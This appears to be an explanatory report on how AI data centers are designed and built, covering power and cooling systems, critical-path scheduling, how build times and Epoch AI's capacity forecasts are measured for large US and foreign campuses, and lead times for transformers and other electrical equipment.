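# Construction Speed, Facility Design and Equipment Lead Times for AI Data Centers

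## What an AI data center consists of and what sets its schedule

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings at most a few kilometers apart, full of computers that train and run AI models. Most of the computing happens on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar specialized chips. Technicians mount dozens of these chips in each cabinet, or rack, and wire the racks together into a cluster so that thousands of chips can share one job. The chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so the industry measures a site's size in megawatts (MW) rather than floor area. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images and permits, listed 96 of them. The largest, Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply its computers with 1,037 MW, roughly what a city like San Diego needs.

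The time it takes to turn bare land into a working cluster depends on equipment deliveries and electricity supply as well as construction speed. Some equipment takes years to arrive, and a utility may take even longer to supply power, so a finished building can stand idle.

### From the grid to the chip

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, publishes a model campus for builders to adapt. The example site in NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview*, from August 2026, covers 157 acres and holds 110,592 GPUs in 1,536 racks. Electricity arrives on a high-voltage transmission line and meets these parts on its way to a chip:

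- The substation is the yard where the utility's line ends and the site's own wiring begins.
- The main power transformers, which stand in the substation, lower the voltage from 230,000 volts to 34,500.
- Switchgear, meaning cabinets of breakers and switches, routes the power around the site and isolates faults.
- Smaller transformers next to the computer halls lower the voltage again, to between 400 and 500 volts.
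- Backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the grid fails.
- Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) cover the minute or so that the generators need to start.
- The rack spreads the power among its chips, after converting it from alternating to direct current.

Data centers lower the voltage in many steps because high voltage reduces power losses in cables but is dangerous and needs thick insulation. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024) explains that a cable loses power in proportion to the square of the current it carries, and a higher voltage needs less current to deliver the same power. Doubling the voltage therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. Engineers keep the voltage high for as long as they can and lower it only near the racks.

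Manufacturers generally build large substation transformers to order because each transmission line has its own characteristics, and in 2024 the wait was already more than a year. Small transformers come in a few standard ratings that many industries use. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe how designers divide a computer hall into blocks of about 2 MW so that each block matches a standard transformer and a standard generator. Most sites also buy spares, which make them more reliable but add to the equipment they have to order. A campus that needs 150 MW could run on two large transformers of 80 megavolt-amperes (for this purpose, nearly the same as megawatts) but would typically install three, so that it can keep running if one fails.

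AI sites have started to install less backup equipment. In NVIDIA's model campus, the UPS protects the central network and indoor cooling equipment but not the GPUs, and the standby generators serve the network core and its cooling. This is presumably because a training run can restart from a saved copy after an outage, whereas a bank's servers can't stop. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports from permit records that operators have often bought enough generators to carry a whole site at its peak, but that the largest AI data centers increasingly have far fewer. Operators then have less equipment to order and install before opening.

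### From the chip to the air

Fans and air conditioning can cool an ordinary rack, which draws around 10 kilowatts, but not the racks in NVIDIA's model campus, which draw 198 to 330 kilowatts, so AI sites pipe liquid to the chips. In the system that Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes, coolant runs through a metal plate on top of each chip and picks up its heat. A coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers near the racks, passes that heat to a separate loop of water and controls the coolant's temperature and pressure. Larger pumps push the water to a central plant, where a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, removes the heat. Outside, a cooling tower releases the heat by evaporating water, or a dry cooler releases it by blowing air across finned tubes.

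Warmer coolant makes the last part easier, since outside air can cool water at 45°C on all but the hottest days. In NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Ali Heydari, the company's head of data center cooling, says some climates need chillers for "maybe 1% of the year." Using chillers so rarely reduces running costs more than it shortens schedules. NVIDIA's model campus still has chillers in both of its central plants, and a builder has to order, install and test them even if they run only four days a year.

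### IT power and facility power

IT power is the most power that a data center's servers, network and storage can draw. Facility power is the most that the whole site can draw, including cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and batteries. On March 24, 2026, Epoch AI put the two buildings then operating at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, at 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power.

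The ratio at Abilene is about 1.4, which Epoch AI also assumes for most operators when it lacks better data. For the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, it assumes 1.2. These estimates are uncertain. Even for Abilene, one of the best-documented sites, Epoch AI's six sources gave figures from 139 to 190 MW for facility power per building.

At Abilene's ratio, a campus with one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of facility power has about 715 MW for computers. Two "one-gigawatt" projects may therefore differ in computing capacity by more than a third if one company announces facility power and the other announces power for computers. NVIDIA's overview doesn't clearly separate the two either. It describes the example site as a 250 MW-class IT load, but the two loads it lists, 240 MW and 22.8 MW, both include mechanical equipment.

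### The stages of a project

A typical project has seven stages.

1. Site and permits. The developer secures land and applies to local authorities, usually for building, water and air quality permits. The diesel generators alone normally make an air permit necessary.
2. Power contract. The utility studies whether its network can carry the load, then commits to an amount and a date. Time to power runs from the request to the day the site can draw electricity.
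3. Equipment orders. The developer orders transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers. The lead time of each is the time from order to delivery on site.
4. Shell. A general contractor puts up the structure and closes the roof.
5. Fit-out. Electricians and pipefitters install the power, cooling and network equipment inside.
6. Commissioning. Engineers test each system, and then all of them together, before the site depends on them.
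7. Burn-in. The operator runs the new computers under heavy load to find faulty parts before real work starts.

Builders don't follow the numbered steps strictly in order. Permits, the power contract and equipment orders can all proceed at once, though a developer who orders early risks paying for equipment before knowing whether the site will go ahead. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* advises contractors to confirm a signed power commitment, with a delivery date, before detailed design begins, because otherwise the building may not have electricity on schedule. Contractors who follow this advice fully can't do detailed design while they wait for the utility to commit.

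Later stages overlap mostly because a campus has many buildings. When Epoch AI looked at Abilene in March 2026, buildings 1 and 2 were operating, 3 and 4 looked complete but were not yet fully running, 5 still had light construction work, and 6 had no chillers. Within one building, crews can fit out the first finished hall while others are still working on the last. Engineers can also commission equipment piece by piece as it arrives, which Construction SuperConference's *Power Strategies for Data Center Construction* describes as a common response to late deliveries. Commissioning this way makes the site harder to keep safe because it puts live electrical equipment in a building where people are still pulling cable.

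Some steps can't overlap. Indoor equipment needs a roof over it, the full test needs every system in place, and burn-in needs working power and cooling.

### The critical path

The chain of dependent jobs that takes the longest sets the earliest date a project can finish. Adding up the length of every stage gives the wrong total because some jobs run side by side. *Ten Best Practices*, a project scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls this chain the critical path. Jobs off the critical path have float, or slack, which is the amount they can slip before the finish date moves.

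In an illustrative project, two paths start on day one. On the building path, permits take 6 months, the shell 18, fit-out 5 and testing 3, for a total of 32 months. On the transformer path, the developer orders the main transformer, which takes 29.5 months to arrive, 2 to install and 3 to test, for a total of 34.5 months. The delivery time is the average of 128 weeks that Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives for power transformers in the second quarter of 2025. Both paths share the same three months of testing, because the final tests need the finished building and the transformer together.

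The building is ready for its tests at month 29, the transformer at month 31.5, and the project finishes at month 34.5. The building path therefore has 2.5 months of float. If the contractor could put up the shell in 10 months instead of 18, the building would be ready at month 21, but it would wait 10.5 months for the transformer and the project would still finish at month 34.5.

The table has some alternatives, with every figure in months.

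| Change to the plan | Building path | Transformer path | Finish | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 0 |
| Shell 8 months faster | 24 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 0 |
| Transformer 8 months sooner | 32 | 26.5 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Both | 24 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 8 |
| Testing 1 month shorter | 31 | 33.5 | 33.5 | 1 |

A developer could get the transformer 8 months sooner by ordering it 8 months before applying for permits, or by buying one that somebody else already has in stock. This would shorten the schedule by only 2.5 months, because the building path then becomes the longer one. GAO's *Best Practice 6* warns that near-critical paths are likely to overtake the critical path and drive the schedule. Once the transformer comes early, a faster shell moves the finish from month 32 to month 26.5, a saving of 5.5 months. Without the early transformer, the faster shell saves nothing.

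Testing is the only item in the table that comes at the end of both paths, so shortening it by a month always shortens the whole schedule by a month. That makes it an attractive place to save time. Adding people to finish a job sooner ("crashing") and overlapping jobs that would ideally run in sequence ("fast tracking") both have drawbacks, and GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists lower quality as a possible side effect of each. In a test program, lower quality means that some faults are found only after the computers are running.

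The example leaves out installing the computers and burning them in, which would add time to both paths. It also probably allows a little too much time at the end of the building path, with five months for fit-out and three more for testing. Epoch AI assumes 150 days, about five months, from a finished roof to first operation, including rack installation and networking. That figure is a default for sites where Epoch AI can't see inside, though, not a measurement.

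The critical path can also change during a project. If the permits take nine months instead of six, the building path grows to 35 months and replaces the transformer path as the critical one. This is why GAO's *Critical Path Management* calls for recalculating the critical path after every status update.

The example assumes that electricity is available when the site needs it. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Five Critical Decisions for Data Center Power Projects* (2026), tells its clients to treat utility reviews, tests that outside parties must witness, and the purchase of equipment with long lead times as the true critical path. *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, already quoted an energy consultant who contrasted a building cycle of one to two years with power that was "three years to none" away. If the utility in the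 example can't energize the site until month 48, the tests run to month 51. Neither the shell nor the transformer affects that date, and the developer could apply for the building permits 19 months late without delaying the project.

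## How build time is measured, and how long large campuses have taken

Build time is the time between a stated start and a stated finish, and companies pick different points for both. The start can be the public announcement, the first permit, the clearing of the land or the arrival of the first rack. The finish can be the first delivery of power, the first computing job or the day the whole campus runs at full capacity. For example, a developer that waits three years for electricity and then builds for 16 months can truthfully report a build time of 16 months.

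The Stargate campus in Abilene has at least five build times, depending on who measures them. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, counts from when the first two buildings began to rise. Its figure of 12 months, in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, is the shortest it has measured. The other rows use the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

| Start | Finish | Months |
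|---|---|---|
| Buildings begin to rise, September 2024 | Developer announces that the first phase is live, September 2025 | 12 |
| Land clearing, May 2024 | First racks arrive, June 2025 | 13 |
| Land clearing, May 2024 | Building 1 fully running, September 2025 | 16 |
| Land clearing, May 2024 | Six of eight buildings delivered, September 2026 | 27 |
| Land clearing, May 2024 | All eight buildings running, November 2026 (estimate) | 29 |

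None of these figures includes the wait for electricity. The site already had a 200 MW substation from 2022, and after an expansion in 2024 it could power the first two buildings. This probably explains much of the speed.

Measuring build time from the announcement instead of the land clearing can add months. QTS, a data center developer, unveiled its campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, in August 2022, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates the land clearing to April 2023. Microsoft's first buildings there opened in October 2025, 38 months after the announcement and 30 months after the land clearing. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta announced the groundbreaking for Hyperion, its campus in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, in December 2024. The clearing began that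 month, so both starting points give the same build time.

Build time is harder to measure for sites that change purpose. GlobeSt, a property news site, reported in January 2026 that Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, began as a conventional data center in 2017 and turned to AI in early 2025. Epoch AI now starts its timeline in April 2022, when land was cleared for the oldest buildings it still counts as part of the AI campus.

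### How Epoch AI dates a campus from outside

Epoch AI first locates a site from news, announcements and permits. It then looks for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite arrive roughly every three days and are sharp enough to date land clearing and finished roofs, unless clouds block the view. Epoch AI buys sharper images to see whether the generators are in place and to count the fans on each cooling unit. Permits give the planned number of buildings and sometimes the expected completion dates.

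Epoch AI then assigns each campus three milestones:

- Construction start is the first visible land clearing or building work, which Epoch AI confirms from images or permits.
- First operation is the first sign that the site is drawing power or running. Where nothing shows this directly, Epoch AI falls back on its 150-day default, or a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't yet in place.
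- The 1 gigawatt date is the earliest date on which the whole campus has that much facility power. Evidence arrives in batches, so a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts when Epoch AI records the crossing.

The power estimates mostly come from the cooling equipment. Because the computers' electricity ends up as heat, the cooling system's capacity is slightly higher than the IT power. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using a model fitted to specifications for hundreds of products. It multiplies by the number of units, then divides by a factor slightly above one to account for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute,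 which is about 212 MW by standard conversions.

Other checks were less exact. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on fan speed. Where Epoch AI had other evidence of IT power, such as a chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI had partly tuned the model on those cases, so its estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives a wider margin, with about 80% of IT power estimates falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 1,000 MW, that is roughly 700 to 1,400 MW.

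The model can also be badly wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW for a building that it now estimates at 369 MW. Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle have no visible outdoor cooling units, so Epoch AI relies on permits, chip counts and roofs instead.

The 150-day assumption looks short for the largest sites. Building 4 at Abilene had a finished roof by September 26, 2025. Oracle, which owns the chips there, posted on April 22, 2026 that 200 MW was operational, which accounts for only the first two buildings. Building 4 therefore needed at least seven months from finished roof to operation. For the last two buildings of New Carlisle's first stage, Epoch AI added four months to its usual five because the cooling units were unfinished.

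Epoch AI also bases some dates partly on how long earlier buildings took. It placed the opening of Abilene's buildings 3 and 4 in May 2026 partly because that matched the 16 months building 1 had taken. Cleanview, citing the developer, reported that the two buildings were still not online in June. An average of Epoch AI's build times will therefore partly reflect its own assumptions.

### Conventional projects and gigawatt campuses

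Building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets, according to Electrical Contractor, which also cites the property firm JLL as putting the average wait for power at four years. The wait for power was 12 to 18 months in 2022, and a 100 MW connection in Northern Virginia now takes about seven years.

The largest AI campuses have been built much faster than these averages. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of facility power. GlobeSt repeated the range as the time from construction to operation, but a campus can open one building long before it reaches a gigawatt.

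The comparison with conventional projects is also somewhat unfair because Epoch AI measures build time from land clearing, not from the request for power. It lists planned sites only once construction has begun and completion looks likely, so its range excludes projects stuck in a utility's queue.

The table covers five of these campuses. Its sources, besides those already named, are Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Meta Prometheus* and *Meta Hyperion*. All five start dates come from satellite images. "Seen or confirmed" means images, drone video or a company statement directly support the figure. "Inferred" means Epoch AI estimated it from finished roofs, construction schedules or the pace of earlier buildings.

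| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Months | Last IT power seen or confirmed | Latest IT power estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | June 2025 (inferred) | 16 | 626 MW, Dec 2025 | 1,037 MW, Oct 2026 (inferred) |
| Abilene | May 2024 | Sept 2025 (seen) | 16 | 618 MW, Sept 2026 | 824 MW, Nov 2026 (inferred) |
| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | Oct 2025 (seen) | 42 | 471 MW, Aug 2026 | 676 MW, Nov 2026 (inferred) |
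| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 (confirmed) | 30 | 321 MW, Oct 2025 | 636 MW, June 2026 (inferred) |
| Hyperion | Dec 2024 | Jan 2028 (projected) | 36 | 0 MW | 1,632 MW, Jan 2028 (projected) |

New Carlisle and Abilene both took 16 months to open, but New Carlisle opened with seven buildings and 398 MW, while Abilene opened with one building and 103 MW. A developer can open a campus sooner by finishing one small building before the rest. Hyperion's first phase is larger than the whole Abilene campus, so its 36 months are better compared with the time other sites need to reach a gigawatt.

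More than a third of the capacity at the four operating sites is inferred. Most of it probably exists, but Epoch AI has had to take back such figures before. A June 2026 Epoch AI chart included Prometheus among the observed record holders, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May (one H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100 chip). Epoch AI now estimates that the site had 419,000 that month.

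Better evidence came in August, when a drone filmed the campus in infrared. The footage showed heat at the roof vents of four of the six newest buildings in one group. The gas plant next to them was running at about 69% of its capacity, which is consistent with four of the six buildings operating. Twelve more buildings to the north looked finished but did not yet have their power plants.

By Epoch AI's usual ratios of facility to IT power, New Carlisle took about 25 months to go from land clearing to 1 gigawatt, and Abilene took about 29 if its last two buildings opened when Epoch AI thinks they did. In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) wrote that build times for gigawatt campuses "can be 2 years or less". So far, Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of Elon Musk's xAI (which 2026 sources call SpaceXAI), is the only large US campus in Epoch AI's forecasts to be built that quickly, and its builders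 started with an existing building.

### The late-2025 forecasts

In the same November 2025 announcement, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably reach 1 gigawatt of facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. The table compares those forecasts with estimated facility power in late November 2026. The estimates are Epoch AI's IT power figures multiplied by its default factors, which are 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the other two.

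| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, Nov 2026 | Facility power, Nov 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 1,037 MW | about 1,240 MW | Reached in March |
| Colossus 2 | February | 1,246 MW | about 1,740 MW | Reached by mid-June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March ("borderline") | 636 MW | about 760 MW | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May | 676 MW | about 810 MW | Not reached |
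| Abilene | July | 824 MW | about 1,150 MW | Reached in early November, if the estimate is right |

Epoch AI's forecasts were too early for all five sites. One site passed 1,000 MW two months late, another passed it four months late, and Abilene probably passed it about four months late. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus are still below 1,000 MW. Even if their total power were 1.4 times their IT power, they would be at about 890 and 950 MW, so both forecasts would still be too early. Measured by IT power alone, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have passed 1,000 MW.

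New Carlisle is the only campus with an independent check. Cleanview's satellite analysis also found that it passed a gigawatt in March 2026. It was the first campus to do so, as Epoch AI had expected. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI supply chain, had ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

The two misses have different causes. At Fairwater Atlanta, the last two of Microsoft's four buildings opened around June instead of March, and the finished site was smaller than forecast. Two more shells are going up on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them. At Prometheus, part of the shortfall comes from a change in what Epoch AI counts. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed six buildings in April 2026 after an industry expert said they weren't for AI, which cut the planned computing capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0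 million H100-equivalents. The rest of the shortfall comes from delays, mostly with the gas plants that power the site. Epoch AI now doesn't expect Prometheus to pass 1 gigawatt of IT power until 2028.

Forecasts for single buildings held up better. Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and Microsoft announced it in April. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, the forecast for the complete campus has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, but Microsoft revised its plan for the later buildings in the meantime. Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and by late November it had 1,475,000.

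Developers' own dates are much less accurate. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, counted nearly 600 projects in the US and elsewhere, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, that developers claimed would open in 2026. It now expects about 200 projects, totaling about 10 gigawatts, to open that year. Adding four months to each of Epoch AI's five dates would have helped someone planning around them, but two of the dates would still have been wrong.

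### The Gulf and China

The planned pace in Abu Dhabi is similar to that in Texas. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said the first 200 MW of a 1-gigawatt campus would go live in 2026. In December 2025, the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund expected that phase to be completed in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

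Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, last updated on November 18, 2026, still listed no operating capacity at the site and estimated that the first two buildings would open in December, 18 months after land clearing. The first building at Abilene took 16 months. The December estimate is weak because Epoch AI's latest sharp image of the site was a year old, and it guessed the date partly from a similar project in Ajman, another emirate, that was more than a year late. Epoch AI expects the site to reach its full gigawatt of IT power in January 2028, about 31 months after land clearing.

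Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data are much smaller. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and should reach 351 MW in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the campus's computing capacity in November 2026 at 7% of Colossus 2's. The campus had about 18% of Colossus 2's power, but Huawei's chips do less computing per watt.

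A copy of Epoch AI's records published by Globaia (2026) gives dates for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing. Alibaba began installing new chillers on three buildings in July 2024, and the buildings were probably running by September 2025 with 85 MW. By January 2026, three more had followed. The 14 months for the first three are close to Abilene's 16, but Alibaba was refitting existing buildings, so it did not have to clear land or put up shells.

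## Lead times for transformers, switchgear, generators and chillers

Even a refit like Alibaba's has to wait for new equipment. In the Americas, a large backup generator now takes about 100 weeks to arrive, while Abilene's first building took about 70 weeks to go from land clearing to operation. A builder who wants new generators on that schedule has to order them at least seven months before clearing the land.

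A published lead time can mean any of these:

- A quoted lead time is the maker's estimate, on the day of the offer, of how long a new order would take.
- A contracted lead time is the one the maker commits to in the signed contract, often with a penalty for lateness.
- An actual lead time is how long the equipment really took to arrive.

Most published lead times appear to be quotes. These can leave out part of the wait, because some manufacturers start counting only after the buyer approves the drawings, and some stop counting when the equipment leaves the factory. But quotes reflect market changes sooner than actual lead times, which describe older orders. For example, a transformer that reaches its site in December 2026 after 128 weeks was ordered in mid-2024.

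### How a queue grows

A factory fills orders roughly in sequence, so a new buyer's wait is roughly the backlog divided by the factory's yearly output. The wait grows whenever new orders exceed output.

Suppose a factory makes 100 transformers a year and has 100 on order, so the wait is one year. Orders then rise to 130 a year while output stays the same.

| End of year | Backlog (units) | Wait (weeks) |
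|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52 |
| 1 | 130 | 68 |
| 2 | 160 | 83 |
| 3 | 190 | 99 |
| 4 | 220 | 114 |
| 5 | 250 | 130 |

After five years of orders exceeding output by 30%, the wait is two and a half times as long. If orders then fall back to 100 a year to match output, the backlog stays at 250 and the wait stays at 130 weeks. If the factory instead expands to 150 units a year while orders stay at 130, the wait drops immediately to 87 weeks because the factory clears the same backlog faster. After that, it falls by only about seven weeks a year.

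The formula leaves out the time to design, build, test and ship the unit, which takes months even with no queue. It also counts orders that buyers may later cancel. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports that some buyers book capacity with several suppliers at once. If 50 of the 250 orders are duplicates, the true wait is two years, but the maker may still quote two and a half.

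The formula fits US data on power transformers fairly well. The average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. If output stayed flat, the formula implies that orders exceeded it by about 37% a year. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that the US was about 30% short of power transformers in 2025.

### Lead times by item

The widest set of recent figures is in *Supply chain* (June 2026) by Linesight, a construction consultancy. For transformers, Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* summarizes a May 2026 report by Rystad Energy, an energy research firm, and Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction* reports a November 2026 survey of Europe's transmission operators. Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, gave its waiting times in an interview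 with S&P Global, *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). The US averages come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026). McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* reports the longest wait for switchgear.

The table converts months to weeks at 52 weeks a year. MVA stands for megavolt-amperes.

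| Equipment | Region | Weeks | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, average | US | 128 | Q2 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Power transformers of 100 MVA or more | Europe and North America | over 104, in some cases 156 to 312 | May 2026 | Power Peak Digest |
| Large transformers from Hitachi Energy | Worldwide | up to 173 | Jan 2026 | S&P Global |
| Transformers for 245,000 to 420,000 volts | Europe | over 156 | Nov 2026 | Li |
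| Distribution transformers, average | US | 30 | Q2 2025 | Congressional Research Service |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers, average | US | 46 | Q2 2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, standard | Not stated | 24 to 32 | May 2026 | Power Peak Digest |
| Low- and medium-voltage switchgear | Americas | low 30s to 40 | 2026 | Linesight |
| Medium-voltage switchgear, longest waits | North America | up to 80 | 2026 | McKinsey |
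| Large generators | Americas | 100 to 105 | Early 2026 | Linesight |
| UPS (battery backup) | Americas | low 30s to 40 | 2026 | Linesight |
| Chillers, air handlers and cooling towers | Worldwide | about 20 to 43 | 2026 | Linesight |
| Factory-built cooling modules | Americas | about 38 | 2026 | Linesight |

Transformer lead times in the table range from 30 weeks to six years mainly because the word "transformer" covers very different machines. US law defines a distribution transformer as one with an input of 34,500 volts or less and an output of 600 volts or less. The Department of Energy adds an upper limit of 5,000 kilovolt-amperes (5 MVA), according to the Congressional Research Service. The small transformers next to the computer halls in NVIDIA's model campus belong to this class by voltage. Makers shipped about 1.5 million distribution transformers in the US in 2021. The substation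 transformers on the same campus take in 230,000 volts, and the heaviest transformers of that general kind weigh up to 450 metric tons.

The surveys also classify large transformers differently. Rystad Energy classifies them by capacity and the European operators by voltage. Wood Mackenzie classifies them by type, so its average lead time of 128 weeks combines fairly small substation units with very large ones. McKinsey writes that "transformers" can take up to 50 weeks in North America, which only makes sense if it means the small ones.

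Estimates of switchgear lead times probably range from 24 to 80 weeks because some describe standard products and others describe the worst cases. Lead times also vary with the maker, the specification and the size of the order, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. A cloud company that orders hundreds of identical cabinets may wait less than a developer who needs one unusual set.

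### How long the wait was before 2020

The Next Web reported in July 2026 that large transformers took roughly 24 to 30 months before the AI boom, and that average US lead times are now near 128 weeks. But 128 weeks is about 29.5 months, which is within the earlier range, so these figures don't show that the average wait has grown.

The earlier figure seems to come from Sightline Climate, a market intelligence firm. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, citing Bloomberg, attributes to the firm an estimate that typical waits were 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now reach five years. Comparing a typical wait with a worst case exaggerates the growth, while The Next Web's version hides it.

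Most other estimates of the earlier wait are much lower:

- Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, gives 7 to 14 months for large power transformers before the pandemic.
- Rystad Energy puts today's two to three years at around twice the 2019 level, which implies 12 to 18 months.
- Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that waits had doubled or tripled since 2019, according to Behr (2025), in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*. Applied to 128 weeks, that gives 43 to 64 weeks, or 10 to 15 months.
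- The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a panel of executives that advises the US president, wrote in NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) that buyers waited "just months" as recently as 2020. It gives about 50 weeks for 2021 and 120 for 2024, both from Wood Mackenzie.

The best baseline for the average wait for a US power transformer is about a year, with a range of 7 to 18 months. The average wait has more than doubled since the baseline period.

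The 24 to 30 months could be right for the largest machines. NS Energy's *Bottlenecks threaten power grid upgrades* reports an International Energy Agency survey in which waits for large power transformers were up to four years, twice as long as in 2021, which implies that the longest waits in 2021 were about two years. The figure could also be a mistake for 24 to 30 weeks, but that is a guess.

The 128-week figure is also about a year and a half old, so the "now" in the claim is out of date. The figure may still be roughly right, because Rystad Energy found that waits had largely stopped growing by May 2026.

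### What limits transformer output

Manufacturers build an average of about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to *Innovation for the transformer supply chain* (Pereira, 2026), a US Department of Energy presentation. Nearly every unit needs its own engineering, which makes automation hard, and skilled workers wind the copper coils by hand. NIAC found that US manufacturers struggle to hire and keep these workers, partly because some factories are in rural areas with few people to recruit.

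A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, a silicon alloy with special magnetic properties. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes it in the US. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reported that the price had almost doubled since January 2020, although it had eased slightly from a peak in late 2023. Copper wire is also a bottleneck because few suppliers make it to the specifications that transformers require.

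Tariffs have made the steel problem worse. When the US put a 25% tariff on imported electrical steel in 2018, manufacturers began to import finished cores from Canada and Mexico instead. Core imports rose from $29 million in 2016 to $205 million in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2025 the US extended the tariff, by then 50%, to cores. Wood Mackenzie also expects tariffs on imported transformers to push more buyers to US factories, which can lengthen the wait for American transformers.

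Makers could have responded to the shortage sooner, but many were afraid of another slump. Demand for grid equipment was flat for about a decade, and some factories closed. Eva Gonzalez Isla, an analyst at BloombergNEF, says in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that manufacturers now suspect "another quick wave." Hitachi Energy's chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, told S&P Global that the company expands only where its backlog or long-term agreements already cover the output. Expansion is also slow once a maker commits to it, because the specialized machinery for a transformer factory can take two to four years to procure, according to Transformers Magazine's *Transformer shortage fuels grid investment*.

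The new US factories will open over several years. POWER lists Siemens Energy's plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, for early 2027, Eaton's in South Carolina for 2027 and Hitachi Energy's in South Boston, Virginia, for 2028. In September 2026 Hitachi Energy also announced a $528 million plant in Mississippi that should start production in 2029. Worldwide, Rystad Energy expects makers to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of yearly capacity in 2026, about 4% of the 2025 total. POWER quotes 119% growth in US demand for power transformers from 2019 to 2025, which is about 14% a year if spread evenly.

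Rystad Energy counts Turkey, China, South Korea and India among the countries with spare factory capacity. JSHP Transformer, a Chinese maker, has reportedly delivered medium-sized distribution units to the US in six months and units for 765,000-volt lines in a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years. US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie data reported by Tom's Hardware.

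This partly supports the brokers in POWER who argue that there is no real shortage and that buyers' habits cause the delays. Utilities that buy only from makers they know will wait the longest. But the brokers overstate their case, because a buyer has to approve an unfamiliar factory's design before relying on its equipment for decades, and US rules restrict Chinese equipment in energy projects that claim federal tax credits.

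Distribution transformers use the same steel, but makers can repeat a design many times. The Department of Energy counted 34 manufacturers in the US market in 2024. They told GAO that factory size and the need to hire and train workers limited their output.

### Switchgear, generators and batteries

Switchgear is mostly assembled from parts, which makes it easier to produce than a large transformer. A cabinet combines breakers, copper bars and control electronics, so the maker can't ship it until the last part arrives. The delay is worse for factory-built power modules that combine switchgear, transformers and batteries. Linesight finds that shortages of several parts at once limit how much time these modules can save.

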